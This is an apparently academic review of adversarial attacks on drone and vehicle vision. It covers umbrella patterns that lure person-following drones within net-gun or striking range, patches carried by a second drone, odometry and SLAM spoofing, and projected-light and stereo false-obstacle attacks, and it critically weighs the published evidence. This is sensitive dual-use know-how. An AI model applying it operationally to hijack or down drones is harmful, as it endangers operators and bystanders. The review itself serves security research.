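Researchers first attacked drone networks by altering the images directly. One early target was DroNet, which steers a drone by visual cues such as obstacles and painted lines. DroNet outputs a steering direction, which sets how fast the drone turns, and a collision probability, which sets how fast it flies forward (*An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine*, 2019). Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that white-box changes to single images could alter both outputs. Their attacks pushed the outputs as far as possible from the correct values, so the attacker could not choose where the drone would go.

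*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested adversarial image perturbations in a closed loop. In a simulated flight toward a car, the attack raised the collision rate from zero to about 75% when the drone relied on an object detector alone. The project also flew a real miniature drone, connected to a desktop computer by Wi-Fi, but the attack was still digital.

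*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) presents a digital attack on three newer trackers that save computing time by adapting how much of the network they use, and tests it on standard collections of recorded drone videos.

### An umbrella that shrinks the box

Xie and colleagues printed their patterns on umbrellas. An umbrella is large and easy to carry, and the person holding it can hide behind it while pointing it at the drone. Earlier physical attacks on trackers had used sheets of paper, which are hard to see from the air, or screens and projectors, which are awkward to use outdoors.

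If a pattern produced a half-size box at 12 m, the drone would approach to 6 m and stop. To keep the drone coming, the box must cover less and less of the umbrella as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore simulate the approach while they optimize the pattern, much as the dirty-road attack simulated the car's motion. They start from a recorded image of a person with an umbrella, estimate the distance from the umbrella's size, and enlarge the image in steps to imitate a closer camera. At each step, they render the pattern on a three-dimensional model of the umbrella and adjust it so that the tracker outputs a small box with high confidence, because a drone may ignore a box with a low score.

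They also use expectation over transformation to vary the lighting, the colors and the angle at which the person holds the umbrella. In later digital tests, the patterns kept most of their effect when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but became much weaker at 30 degrees.

The researchers first tested the patterns by digitally inserting them into recorded videos of four people in several outdoor places. They targeted MixFormer, a recent tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older one. As a baseline, they covered the umbrella with a printed picture of the person being followed. The picture resembles the template and is smaller than the real person, so it can shrink the box without any optimization.

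| Test videos | Optimized pattern | Printed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Same person and place as in training | 53.6% | 36.0% |
| New place | 61.8% | 27.3% |
| New person | 56.6% | 15.0% |
| New person and place | 34.0% | 12.6% |

These percentages are success rates averaged over many limits on the box's size and confidence. For each pair of limits, a frame counts as a success if the box lies entirely within the umbrella, covers less than the set share of it, and has a confidence above the set threshold. The averages are therefore not the share of frames in which the attack worked. A pattern that always produced a confident box covering just under half the umbrella would still pull the drone closer, but it would score only a little over 50%.

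The pattern scored higher in new places than in familiar ones. Each group had only six or seven videos, so differences between the videos may have affected the scores as much as familiarity did. Scores dropped sharply when both the person and the place were new, although Xie and colleagues call them "slightly lower". Even then, the optimized pattern scored far higher than the printed picture.

The advantage over the picture depended on simulating the approach. Without that step, the optimized patterns averaged 33.9%, slightly below the picture. The full method scored 78.7% against MixFormer, compared with 46.3% for the picture, but the picture did slightly better against one version of SiamRPN.

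The patterns were much less effective on trackers other than the one they were optimized for. Those made with the full method averaged only 4.0%. Those made without simulating the approach averaged 13.1%, and the best of them, optimized against MixFormer, reached 18.2%. The MixFormer pattern looks somewhat like a standing person, which may explain why it worked on other trackers, since a human shape closely matches the template of any tracker following a person. The full method produces patterns that exploit the details of one network.

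### A drone carried by hand

For the first physical tests, the researchers had umbrellas printed with adversarial patterns and filmed them with a smartphone at different distances. The patterns shrank the tracker's bounding box at up to 20 m, the usual limit for following a person with a consumer drone, and some still worked at 30 to 40 m.

They then built a following drone with a camera and an onboard computer, but did not fly it in the attack tests. One person pointed the umbrella at the drone while another carried the drone forward along the ground until the box returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, with the same person and place as in the training videos.

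The researchers set three distance limits. A net gun can capture a drone within 9 m, a known attack that shines light into its cameras works within 6 m, and a person can hit it with the umbrella within 0.5 m. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 m in every run, and all but one also brought it within 6 m in every run. The exception did so in six of seven runs. Only patterns optimized with the simulated approach brought the drone within 0.5 m. The researchers printed two of these, for different trackers, and both brought the drone that close from all seven starting distances.

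These 100% success rates come from a test in which a person carried the drone and could wait for a stable box and move in a straight line at any speed. A drone in free flight tilts as it accelerates, can overshoot, and may lose the target while turning. The test shows where the controller's rule would bring the drone if the drone carried out every movement perfectly.

Some runs started within 9 m, so the results for the 9 m limit are weaker than they look. If the starting distances were one meter apart, four of the seven runs started within that limit. The results for the 0.5 m limit are more convincing, since every run started far outside it. But seven runs are too few to show that an attack is reliable.

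### Flights against three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues also tested three consumer drones whose trackers they knew nothing about. Each made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 8 |

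These flights are the strongest evidence so far that a printed pattern can change the course of a consumer drone. The Mini 4 Pro's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended. In one demonstration, the researchers then caught the drone with a net gun. In another, the person holding the umbrella used it to knock down a HoverAir that had come within reach. The researchers informed the manufacturers before publishing.

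With only ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The distances were also approximate, since the researchers estimated them from markers on the ground and an observer walking beside the drone's path.

Only the umbrella with the human-like pattern worked on the commercial drones. The researchers had optimized that pattern against MixFormer without simulating the approach, so the most effective method in the white-box tests contributed nothing to the commercial results. This fits the transfer scores. It may also explain why the Mini 4 Pro came closer without ever reaching the umbrella, since patterns made without a simulated approach never reached 0.5 m in the hand-carried tests either. Xie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its tracker more carefully than the two lighter drones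 do.

To rule out simpler causes, the researchers repeated the test with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. Another umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed, so the pattern mattered, not just the covering of the person. But the pattern looked like a small human figure, and the researchers don't report testing the commercial drones with an ordinary printed picture of a person. If such a picture worked equally well, the drones' weakness would be that they follow any convincing image of a person, and an attacker could exploit it without knowing anything about neural networks.

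The umbrella's pattern does not seem to attract much suspicion. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella when it isn't raining, and only 10 people picked this umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. But the survey covered the view from the ground, while a drone's operator would also see the tracking box shrink on the screen and could take over.

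An attacker can also disrupt a tracker without using a visual pattern. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb the motion sensor that stabilizes a drone's camera, so that the camera swung away and the tracker picked up a different person. In flight tests, which required a device attached to the drone, this made a commercial drone's built-in tracker switch targets in 60% of trials, and switch or lose its target in 80%. The paper's overall success rate of 95.5% comes mostly from tests with the drone standing on a platform.

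### Patterns carried by another drone

An attacker who is not the person being followed needs another way to put a pattern in front of the drone's camera. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues proposed attaching the pattern to a second drone, which can move it around in the targeted drone's view.

The attack targeted PULP-Frontnet, a neural network small enough to run on a palm-sized drone. It takes grayscale images of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates a person's position and orientation relative to the drone. A controller then moves the drone to keep the person in the center of the image. An attacker who can control the network's estimate of the person's position can therefore choose which way the drone moves.

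One pattern has to produce several false positions, because the attacking drone can't carry a new one for every turn. The researchers therefore optimized the pattern P together with its size and place in the image. For each false position p̄ₖ, they looked for a placement Tₖ that minimizes the average of

‖p̄ₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖

over the stored images C, where f is the network and "place" inserts the pattern into the image. The placement tells the attacking drone where to fly. To send the victim to the left, for example, it moves to the spot where the pattern appears at the size and position that make the network report a person on the left.

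In tests on stored images, one pattern worked well for up to about four false positions. Positions near the top and bottom of the image were harder to produce, apparently because few training images showed people there. Starting the optimization from a picture of a face sometimes helped. The best of three patterns made this way had less than half the error of a pattern started from random noise, but another was no better than the one started from noise.

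*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several patterns. The attacking drone carries one on each side and turns to show the one it needs. In image tests, three patterns gave much better control than one, and five improved it only slightly more.

The study also shows that small changes in a network can make a pattern less effective. The version of PULP-Frontnet that runs on the drone stores its parameters as rounded whole numbers. With one optimization method, a pattern made for the unrounded network had an error of 0.192 on the rounded one, compared with 0.048 for a pattern made for the rounded network. With another method, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.052 and 0.046. An attacker could therefore lose much of the effect by using a copy of the network that was correct except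 for its number format.

For the flight tests, the attacking drone tried to guide the victim along a smooth curve that moved up to 0.5 m to either side. The researchers measured the victim's average distance from this path:

| In view of the victim | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Both | 0.34 m |

The victim came closest to the intended path when both the attacking drone and a person were present, but this was partly a coincidence. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the person did draw the victim away from the attacker in the second half of the test, as expected, but happened to be walking in a direction that brought it closer to the path. The attacking drone also had to fly slowly because of the pattern's air resistance.

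Even 0.34 m is a large error on a path only 1 m wide. If the curve was roughly a sine wave, a victim that hovered at its midpoint would have been about 0.32 m from it on average, so the distances alone do not show that the attacker controlled the victim's path. The researchers have stronger evidence that the victim followed the attacking drone when no person was present, and sometimes when a person was. This shows that a flying pattern can distract a real drone, which is much less than the "full control" described as the aim in both papers.

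### Why these drones are easier targets than large aircraft

A drone follows a person from a few meters away, so its camera can resolve an adversarial pattern. With the LARD 2.0 camera settings, an object 1 m wide spans about 74 pixels at 12 m, but only about three at 280 m, the closest distance in that dataset. Many drones have sharper cameras.

The attacker also controls what the camera is pointed at. The person with the umbrella can turn it toward the drone, try again if nothing happens, and crouch to hide the rest of their body, which Xie and colleagues found made the attack more likely to succeed. An attacker would have to alter the runway to do the same to a landing aircraft. An intruder aircraft could carry a pattern, but its pilot could not keep the pattern facing another aircraft's camera for long.

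The drones in these tests use images from one camera to follow a person. The size of the box around the person doesn't reliably indicate distance, because people differ in height and can crouch or turn. A landing system, by contrast, can check its image against the runway's known dimensions, and an airliner would normally have other sources of position data as well.

Small drones also react quickly. A drone following at 2 m needs to travel only 1.5 m to come within reach, which takes 0.3 seconds at the speed recorded for the Mini 4 Pro. The simulated attacks on taxiing aircraft, by contrast, had to mislead the network for many seconds before the aircraft left the pavement. A person flying a consumer drone for fun may have no time to notice or correct the error.

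## Attacks on visual odometry, mapping and place recognition

A drone that navigates by camera keeps a running estimate of its position, and a misleading pattern can introduce an error that remains long after the drone has passed it. By contrast, a drone that follows a person steers by the current image, so an attack on it largely ends when the pattern leaves the view.

### Drift and correction

Visual odometry estimates the camera's motion from each image to the next, and the navigator chains these small motions together. If δₜ is the estimated motion between images t and t + 1, written as a matrix that combines a rotation with a shift, the total motion over L steps is the product

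δ₀ · δ₁ · … · δ_(L−1).

An error in any one factor stays in the product, so the estimated position gradually drifts away from the true one.

If the odometry overestimates every distance by 2%, the estimated position is 200 m too far ahead after 10 km unless another source corrects it. Scale is a weak point for a single camera because a short movement past small, nearby objects can produce the same images as a long movement past large, distant ones.

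A steady error causes much more drift than a random one. If the 2% error changed sign at random every 100 m, the total after 10 km would typically be only about 20 m. An attacker who wants a large drift therefore has to push the estimate the same way for a long time, unless the attack affects heading. If a pattern that is in view for only a few seconds leaves the estimated heading wrong by one degree, the position error grows to about 175 m after the drone flies 10 km in a straight line.

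Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) limits drift by recognizing places the camera has seen before. The navigator builds a map of landmarks as it moves and checks the camera's current view against it. When it finds a match, called a loop closure, it adjusts the whole path and map so that the two visits coincide. This can remove 200 m of drift in one step, but a false match moves an accurate position estimate to the wrong place.

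### A patch beside the flight path

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, attacked TartanVO, a neural network for visual odometry. They looked for a pattern that would move the end of the estimated path as far as possible from the true end. To insert the pattern P into an image, they used

I′ = H(P) ⊙ (I₁ − I₀) + I₀,

where H gives the pattern the correct perspective for that camera position, and I₀ and I₁ show the same scene with the patch area completely dark and completely bright. This keeps every inserted color within the range that the surface could show in that light. They optimized the pattern with projected gradient descent over whole flight paths.

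In the simulated city, the patch was a 30 m square on the side of a building, and the drone started about 50 m away. For the real data, the researchers flew a small DJI Tello drone indoors toward a screen 7.2 m away, while a motion-capture system recorded its true path. They inserted the patch into the recorded frames afterward, using markers on the screen to position it. The drone's camera never filmed a printed patch, although the paper's title includes the word "physical".

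The table gives the deviation as a share of the distance traveled. The values without an attack follow from the ratios in the paper.

| Test | Path | Share of image covered | Deviation without attack | Deviation with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, a patch for each path | 10 m | 22% | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one patch for all paths | 10 m | 22% | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, new starting positions | 10 m | 22% | 26% | 61% |
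| Simulated, new starting positions, smaller patch | 10 m | 7.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Simulated closed loop | 45 m | Varied | 63% | 71% |
| Indoor frames, a patch for each path | 1.56 m | 9% | 15% | 34% |
| Indoor frames, new starting positions | 1.56 m | 9% | 15% | 19% |

The first three rows show that an optimized pattern can badly mislead this network. Random patterns, and the best pattern with its pixels shuffled, slightly reduced the deviation, so the effect came from the pattern's structure, not its colors. The researchers gave the network the true scale of the motion, so the attack worked without any error in scale. On a straight path of the correct length, a 103% deviation means the estimated direction was wrong by about 60 degrees.

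The evidence for harm in flight is much weaker. In the closed-loop test, where the estimated position steered the simulated drone, the attack increased the average deviation after 45 m from about 28 m to 32 m. The system was too inaccurate to navigate by even without the attack, possibly in part because the comparison scene replaced the patch with a plain dark square that gave the network nothing to track. The test also had only ten flights, so it does little to support the paper's warning that a patch could put a vehicle on a collision course.

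Reducing the patch from 30 m to about 19 m on each side removed most of its effect. In the indoor frames, a patch optimized from other starting positions added only about 6 cm of error over 1.56 m.

A moving pattern could imitate the camera's own motion more directly. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori shifted a patch's content steadily in one direction and reported serious deviations in odometry that tracks hand-designed features, but they tested this only in simulation.

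### Noise on the mapping camera's images

Many mapping systems reduce each image to a few hundred distinctive points, such as corners, and match them from frame to frame. Some now use a neural network to find these points. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked one such system, GCN-SLAM, without using its parameters. They computed adversarial noise with the fast gradient sign method on an ordinary image classifier, then added it to GCN-SLAM's input images.

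They tested five indoor recordings from a camera that also measures depth. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.005 to 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the middle budget of 0.10 is about 26 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easily visible. At that budget the results were:

| Recording | Average position error, no attack | Average position error, attack | Frames lost, no attack | Frames lost, attack |
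|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 76% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14% | 27% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| fr1_room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 39% |

A frame counts as lost when the system cannot estimate a position from it. With the budget halved to 0.05, the system still lost 76% of frames in the first recording but none in the last. At 0.005, about one brightness step, the attack had little effect. The recordings around desks were the hardest to disrupt, probably because the camera moved little and many objects were in view.

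The average position error understates the damage because Gkeka and colleagues filled in each lost frame with the last position the system had found. In a small room, the true position is never far from the last one found, so the system could lose three quarters of the frames and still have an average error of 0.39 m. A drone crossing open country at 10 m/s would be 100 m from its last known position ten seconds after losing track. A reported loss is still safer than a wrong position reported with high confidence, as it is when a landing system loses the runway.

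Gkeka and colleagues attribute the failures to the noise differing in every frame, which makes the detected points shift irregularly and no longer match. A fixed object in the scene therefore could not reproduce the attack. The researchers designed the noise to fool a classifier rather than the mapping system, but they do not report a comparison with random noise of the same strength. Noise designed against three different classifiers produced almost the same results, as might happen if any strong noise could cause the failures.

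In the fr1_room recording, attacking only 39% of the frames, chosen because the system was slow to process the preceding frame, gave an average error of 0.61 m. With noise on the depth images, the system failed to estimate a single position. The attack also increased the number of lost frames in a second system, DXSLAM, but DXSLAM lost more than half the frames in three of the five recordings even without an attack.

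### Patterns that create false matches

Mapping systems that use hand-designed features instead of a neural network are also vulnerable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, hid many nearly identical features in advertising posters. The software readily selects these features but cannot tell them apart, so it matches the wrong ones and computes a false motion. The team tested the posters beside a road with a real vehicle and reported localization errors of up to 713%. This maximum gives little indication of the typical error, but the study is one of the few to test a pattern outdoors with a moving camera.

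Later stages of a mapping system can correct a tracking error moments after it occurs. *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, by Xu, Deng and colleagues, distinguishes three stages: tracking estimates the position in every frame, local mapping adjusts recent positions and landmarks together, and loop closing adjusts the entire map. The correction starts only when the view has changed enough for the system to store a new reference frame. A vehicle waiting at a red light can therefore accumulate errors for hundreds of frames, and a hovering drone could have the same problem.

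Xu and colleagues consider a false loop closure more serious than a missed one, because the system may still recognize a missed place in the next frames, while a false match spreads a large error through the whole map. *SoK* (2022), a study of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, demonstrates a false match on ORB-SLAM2, a widely used system. Added patches and objects made a T-junction resemble a straight road elsewhere on the map. The software found 34 matching points, accepted the match and moved the vehicle's estimated position there.

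Xu and colleagues reproduced this on recorded driving data but call such conspicuous patches impractical in the real world. Their method searches a route for the views where small changes would do the most harm. They tested it on four public datasets and a physical ground robot.

### Place recognition and attack detectors

Place recognition can also work without a map of landmarks. A neural network turns the current image into a long list of numbers, called a descriptor, and the software compares it with stored descriptors of known places. It then uses the location of the place with the most similar descriptor as the position estimate.

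Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, attacked the descriptors directly by overwriting part of the current descriptor with random values, values from an earlier image or values from a randomly chosen stored place. Their main experiment did not alter any image or scene, so a real attacker would need access to the navigation computer.

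Replacing descriptor values with random ones had little effect because it increases the distance to every stored place by about the same amount. Copying values from a stored place did the most harm. If D is the distance between the current descriptor and the wrong place's descriptor, copying a fraction p of the wrong place's values reduces the squared distance to that place to about (1 − p)D² and raises the squared distance to the right place by about pD². The wrong place becomes the closer match once p exceeds one half. This fits the sharp rise in error that Malone and colleagues saw when their attacks replaced 40% to 50% of the values.

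They then asked how good an attack detector must be to help a robot. The robot had two speeds. In each part of the route, one speed carried a 10% chance of attack per image and the other a 70% chance, and the robot did not know which was which. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and kept the one with fewer alarms. The detectors were simulated, with fixed rates of correct and false alarms. The alarm counts below follow from those rates. The last column covers three recognition networks in an office and on a campus.

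| Attacks detected / false alarms | Alarms per 100 images, safer speed | Alarms per 100 images, riskier speed | Reduction in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50 | 50 | None to speak of |
| 60% / 40% | 42 | 54 | 20–30% |
| 75% / 25% | 30 | 60 | 42–60% |
| 95% / 5% | 14 | 68 | 55–76% |

A detector that caught 75% of attacks and falsely flagged 25% of clean images roughly halved the mean error. At the safer speed, three quarters of its alarms would be false, but the robot only had to detect which speed produced more alarms. That advantage depends on the artificial rule linking attacks to speed. Malone and colleagues intend speed to stand for any choice a vehicle can make, such as its route or sensors. If no choice reduces the attacks, a detector can still reject suspect images, but this one would also discard a quarter of the clean ones.

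The largest errors hardly changed, staying between about 32 and 36 m in the office and between 79 and 82 m on the campus, even with 95% detection. For a navigator that accepts each match as a correction, one such error could matter more than the mean error, which was below 1.5 m even without a detector.

In a separate test on images from a car, Malone and colleagues changed the pixels instead, using the fast gradient sign method on the place recognition network MixVPR. The share of images MixVPR placed within 3 m of the true location fell from 86% to 25%. The same altered images lowered the scores of three other networks by 11 to 22 percentage points, so the attack transferred only partly. Because the researchers used the true locations to design the noise, these results are closer to an upper limit than to what an outside attacker could expect.

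A large pattern in the scene can also cause errors in a network that estimates a vehicle's position from a single image. *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (2022) tested such a pattern on a billboard at a junction in a simulated city, and the vehicle failed to reach its destination.

### Matching the ground to satellite images

An aircraft flying without satellite navigation could correct its drift by matching the ground below to stored satellite images. *NGPS* (2026) describes a drone system that does this from 60 to 150 m above the ground. Its typical position error over five flights was 2.94 m, about 3.5 times smaller than that of odometry based on one camera and inertial sensors.

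There appear to be no published adversarial attacks on this kind of matching. *ReLATE* (2026) notes that most evaluations of drone-to-satellite matching assume clean images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Cross-View Geo-Localization Models* tests the related task of matching ground-level photographs to aerial images, but under bad weather and sensor noise rather than deliberate attack. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) similarly tests seven mapping systems under rain, fog, blur and dropped frames.

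*NGPS* uses its estimated velocity to predict which part of the satellite image to search. A narrow search area excludes distant false matches, so a single wrong match cannot move the position estimate very far. But if an attack on the odometry moved the search area away from the true position, the system would miss the correct match.

Altitude makes a printed pattern much harder to use. From 100 m up, a downward-facing camera with the field of view simulated by Nemcovsky and colleagues would see about 168 by 117 m of ground. A patch filling 22% of that view would have to be about 66 m on each side. Even the 7.5% patch, which had little effect, would be 38 m on each side, and a drone flying at 15 m/s would pass it in about ten seconds. Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which a drone or an aircraft flew outdoors past a printed pattern designed to mislead its odometry, mapping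 or place recognition.

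## Attacks with projected light

An operator can change a projected pattern many times a second, which isn't possible with stickers, umbrellas or posters. The operator can shine the light onto a surface in the camera's view or straight into the lens.

A pattern projected onto a surface becomes part of the scene, so the camera records it correctly and a person nearby could see it too. A lamp aimed into the lens changes only the image. It overexposes part of the sensor, which appears as glare, and its light reflects between the glass elements, causing lens flare, which appears as colored blobs where the scene contains nothing. If the lamp is bright enough, the camera's automatic exposure also darkens the rest of the picture.

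### Why daylight hides a projected pattern

A surface's brightness is proportional to the light falling on it, measured in lux (lumens per square meter). Projected light adds to the light already there. If the ambient light is Eₐ and the projector adds Eₚ, the lit part is brighter than its surroundings by a factor of

(Eₐ + Eₚ) / Eₐ = 1 + Eₚ / Eₐ.

The surface's color cancels out, so only the ratio of the two light levels matters. For a projector that adds 100 lux:

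| Typical conditions | Ambient light | Increase in brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Lit street at night | 10 lux | 1,000% |
| Dim corridor | 100 lux | 100% |
| Dark, overcast day | 1,000 lux | 10% |
| Bright, overcast day | 10,000 lux | 1% |
| Direct sunlight | 100,000 lux | 0.1% |

A projected pattern that doubles the pavement's brightness at 100 lux adds only 1% at 10,000 lux, where it is almost invisible. If the camera records the pavement at the middle of its 0-to-255 scale and responds in proportion to the light, that 1% raises a pixel's value by little more than one step. The simulated attack on the small taxiing network needed changes of about seven steps. To brighten pixels that much at 10,000 lux, a projector would have to add roughly 550 lux over everything in view. The attack also darkened some pixels, which a projector cannot do.

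Projected light is easier to see when it is concentrated on a small area. Three lumens focused on one square centimeter give 30,000 lux, enough to show up on a bright day, but spread over 10 m² they give only 0.3 lux. A laser dot can therefore remain visible in conditions that would wash out a projected picture.

### Moving the ground under a drone

Many small drones hold their position with a downward-facing camera. The software picks out corners in the image of the ground and measures how far they move between frames, a method called optical flow. It treats the ground as still, so when the corners move, it registers the movement as drift by the drone and steers to compensate.

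The Lucas–Kanade method, a common way to compute this motion, assumes that a small patch of the image moves without changing its appearance. Each pixel in the patch then gives one equation,

Iₓ · vₓ + I_y · v_y = −Iₜ,

where Iₓ and I_y are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, Iₜ is its change over time, and vₓ and v_y are the unknown velocities. A patch has many pixels and only two unknowns, so the software finds the velocities that fit best. Nothing in the equation distinguishes a moving camera from a moving pattern.

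Davidson, Wu and colleagues exploited this assumption in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016). They measured in simulation how far an attacker could mislead the Lucas–Kanade method, then demonstrated the attack on two consumer-grade drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. Zhou, Yan and colleagues write in *DoubleStar* (2021) that an earlier attack, apparently this one, controlled a drone indoors from at most 3 m away.

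Brighente's *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, describes an attack in which the attacker projects sharp-edged shapes onto the ground and sweeps them in one direction, and the drone follows. Because the software averages the motion of all the corners, the attacker needs to create many of them. If a share s of the corners comes from a pattern moving at speed v, and the rest belong to the real ground, the average is zero when the drone moves at s · v. A pattern that supplies half the corners would therefore pull the drone at half the pattern's speed. The attack is easier over a plain floor, which has few corners of its own.

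Davidson and colleagues also proposed a defense based on RANSAC, a procedure that searches for the motion shared by most of the corners and ignores the rest. This should stop a few moving spots from shifting the average, but RANSAC could still select the false motion if the projected corners outnumber the real ones. They also developed a more robust, weighted version.

### False obstacles in a stereo camera

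A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the difference between their images. If b is the distance between the lenses, f their focal length and D the sideways shift of an object between the two images, the object's distance is

z = f · b / D.

A nearby object shifts more than a distant one. The calculation works only if the software matches the same object in both images, and DoubleStar causes a false match. Zhou and colleagues aimed one lamp at each lens, so that a different lamp looked brighter in each image. The software then treated the two bright spots as one object. When the beams cross on their way to the lenses, the false distance is

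z′ = z · b / (b + d),

where d is the distance between the lamps. With lenses 12 cm apart and lamps 1 m apart, a pair of lamps 4 m away looks like an obstacle at 0.43 m. Lens flare can cause a similar mismatch between the colored blobs in the two images.

The attack needs no access to the camera's software and no optimized pattern. It also does not depend on a neural network. Two classical matching programs produced false depths when Zhou and colleagues inserted bright patches into the programs' input images. When the researchers then gave images from the physical attack to three depth-estimating networks, the glare caused false depths in all three and the flare in two. The third network apparently smoothed the flare away.

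The main physical tests used two projectors and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone outdoors, at night (0 lux) and by day (4,000 lux). The drone's avoidance system reacts to obstacles closer than 6 m. The attack produced a false obstacle within that limit from up to 13 m away at night and 8 m by day. The paper's headline range of 15 m at night uses a looser standard, because at that distance the drone reported an obstacle 16 m away, too far to trigger avoidance.

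In flight, the drone stopped in front of a false obstacle while the pilot was still pushing the throttle forward. In a mode that lets the drone steer around obstacles while following a subject, two flashlights made it drift off its path from about 7 m away. Zhou and colleagues give no success rate for these flights. They say the attack also worked in rain, snow and wind when the drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground, but could fail at greater speed or height.

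The attacker has less control over the drone than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Their "fine-grained trajectory manipulation" result comes from a simulation in which they inserted the false depths directly. In the physical tests, when both projectors lit both lenses from 13 m away at night, the false distance ranged from 1.5 to 16 m. With uncrossed beams, the formula predicted about 1 m for most distances between 4 and 8 m, but at night the drone measured 10.5 m or more.

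The daytime tests were already close to the attack's limit. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack can fail above 4,000 lux, because the camera shortens its exposure and captures the background clearly. That light level is typical of an overcast day, and direct sunlight is about 25 times brighter.

*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* presents an attack that more closely resembles the adversarial patch. A low-cost projector sends an optimized pattern into the lens, where flare and automatic exposure create a false object or alter a real one. The optimization models how the pattern changes between the projector and the final image. In tests on three cameras, success depended on distance. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier attack of this kind, GhostImage, was harder to carry out on lenses with anti-reflection coatings, which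 most commercial cameras now have. GhostImage also required pixel-accurate aiming, which is difficult to sustain on a moving target.

### Projections that move a tracking box

In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) projected noise onto the surroundings of a tracked car or pedestrian. Their method, AttrackZone, targets Siamese trackers such as SiamRPN, one of the networks in the umbrella tests. The attacker tries to move the tracker's box away from a real obstacle, or to move the box of a harmless object into the vehicle's path.

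AttrackZone first uses a three-dimensional scan to find surfaces that can show a projection, which excludes the sky and glass. It then computes noise to project onto them so that the tracker selects the attacker's box instead of the correct one. It discards any pattern that makes the box jump so abruptly that a standard motion filter would correct it. The attacker can prepare the noise in advance for a known route or compute it during the attack from another camera with a similar view.

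The physical tests used a small portable projector in quiet settings, including residential streets at night. The prepared noise succeeded in 89% of tests and the live noise in 81%, averaged over three trackers. Successful attacks typically took 0.3 to 3 seconds. The live tests consisted of only 22 attacks, each scored with all three trackers, so the reported percentages are not fully independent. One reported rate, 88.3%, is impossible with the six attacks in its group and may be a misprint for 83.3%.

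A test counted as successful if the box moved far enough in the recorded video. Muller and colleagues infer that a car would then crash or stop, but no car in the tests drove itself using the tracker. In one demonstration, a lidar still detected the obstacle in its real position after the attack had moved the box.

Even at night, other lamps, such as the tail lights of the car ahead, caused half of the failures with prepared noise by washing out the projection. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that daytime use would require a much more powerful projector and that flat, open fields offer few surfaces to project onto.

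Xie and colleagues, who developed the umbrella attack on drones that follow people, object to projectors for the same reasons. They argue that projection needs suitable lighting and a nearby flat surface, while these drones usually operate outdoors in good light, where the attacker controls little of the scene. They were promoting a rival method, but the limits reported by Muller and colleagues support their argument.

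Covering enough of the camera's image is another difficulty. In the successful physical tests, the noise covered about 62% of the image on average. Failed attacks covered a similar share, so the minimum coverage needed is unknown. On an open airfield, a level camera sees sky in roughly the upper half of its image, so noise projected onto the pavement and grass could not cover 62%.

### Phantom road signs

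A projected picture can also mislead a driver-assistance system without optimized noise. Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019) reports on *MobilBye*, a study in which Dudi Nassi and colleagues used a projector on a drone to display false road signs too briefly for people to notice. A Mobileye driver-assistance system classified them as real.

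These pictures are called phantoms. The network correctly recognizes the sign in the picture, but the system doesn't check whether the sign is a physical object. A projection lasting a tenth of a second appears in three frames of ordinary video, which may be enough for software that acts on a brief sighting.

The system in the study did not drive the car, so Boing Boing saw little potential for direct harm. But it reported that Mobileye considered the same level of image recognition sufficient for semi-autonomous vehicles, which could use other inputs such as GPS to catch errors.

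### Runways and taxiways by day and at night

A false taxiway line has to look as bright as paint. If white paint reflects 50% of the light and asphalt 10%, the asphalt needs five times its normal illumination to match the paint, so the projector has to add four times the ambient light. In ambient light of 10,000 lux, that is 40,000 lux. Based on the earlier comparison with cars, a false line might have to mislead an aircraft for about 66 m. A line that long and 15 cm wide covers about 10 m², so it would need 400,000 lumens, the output of a hundred 4,000-lumen office projectors. Direct sunlight would raise the requirement tenfold.

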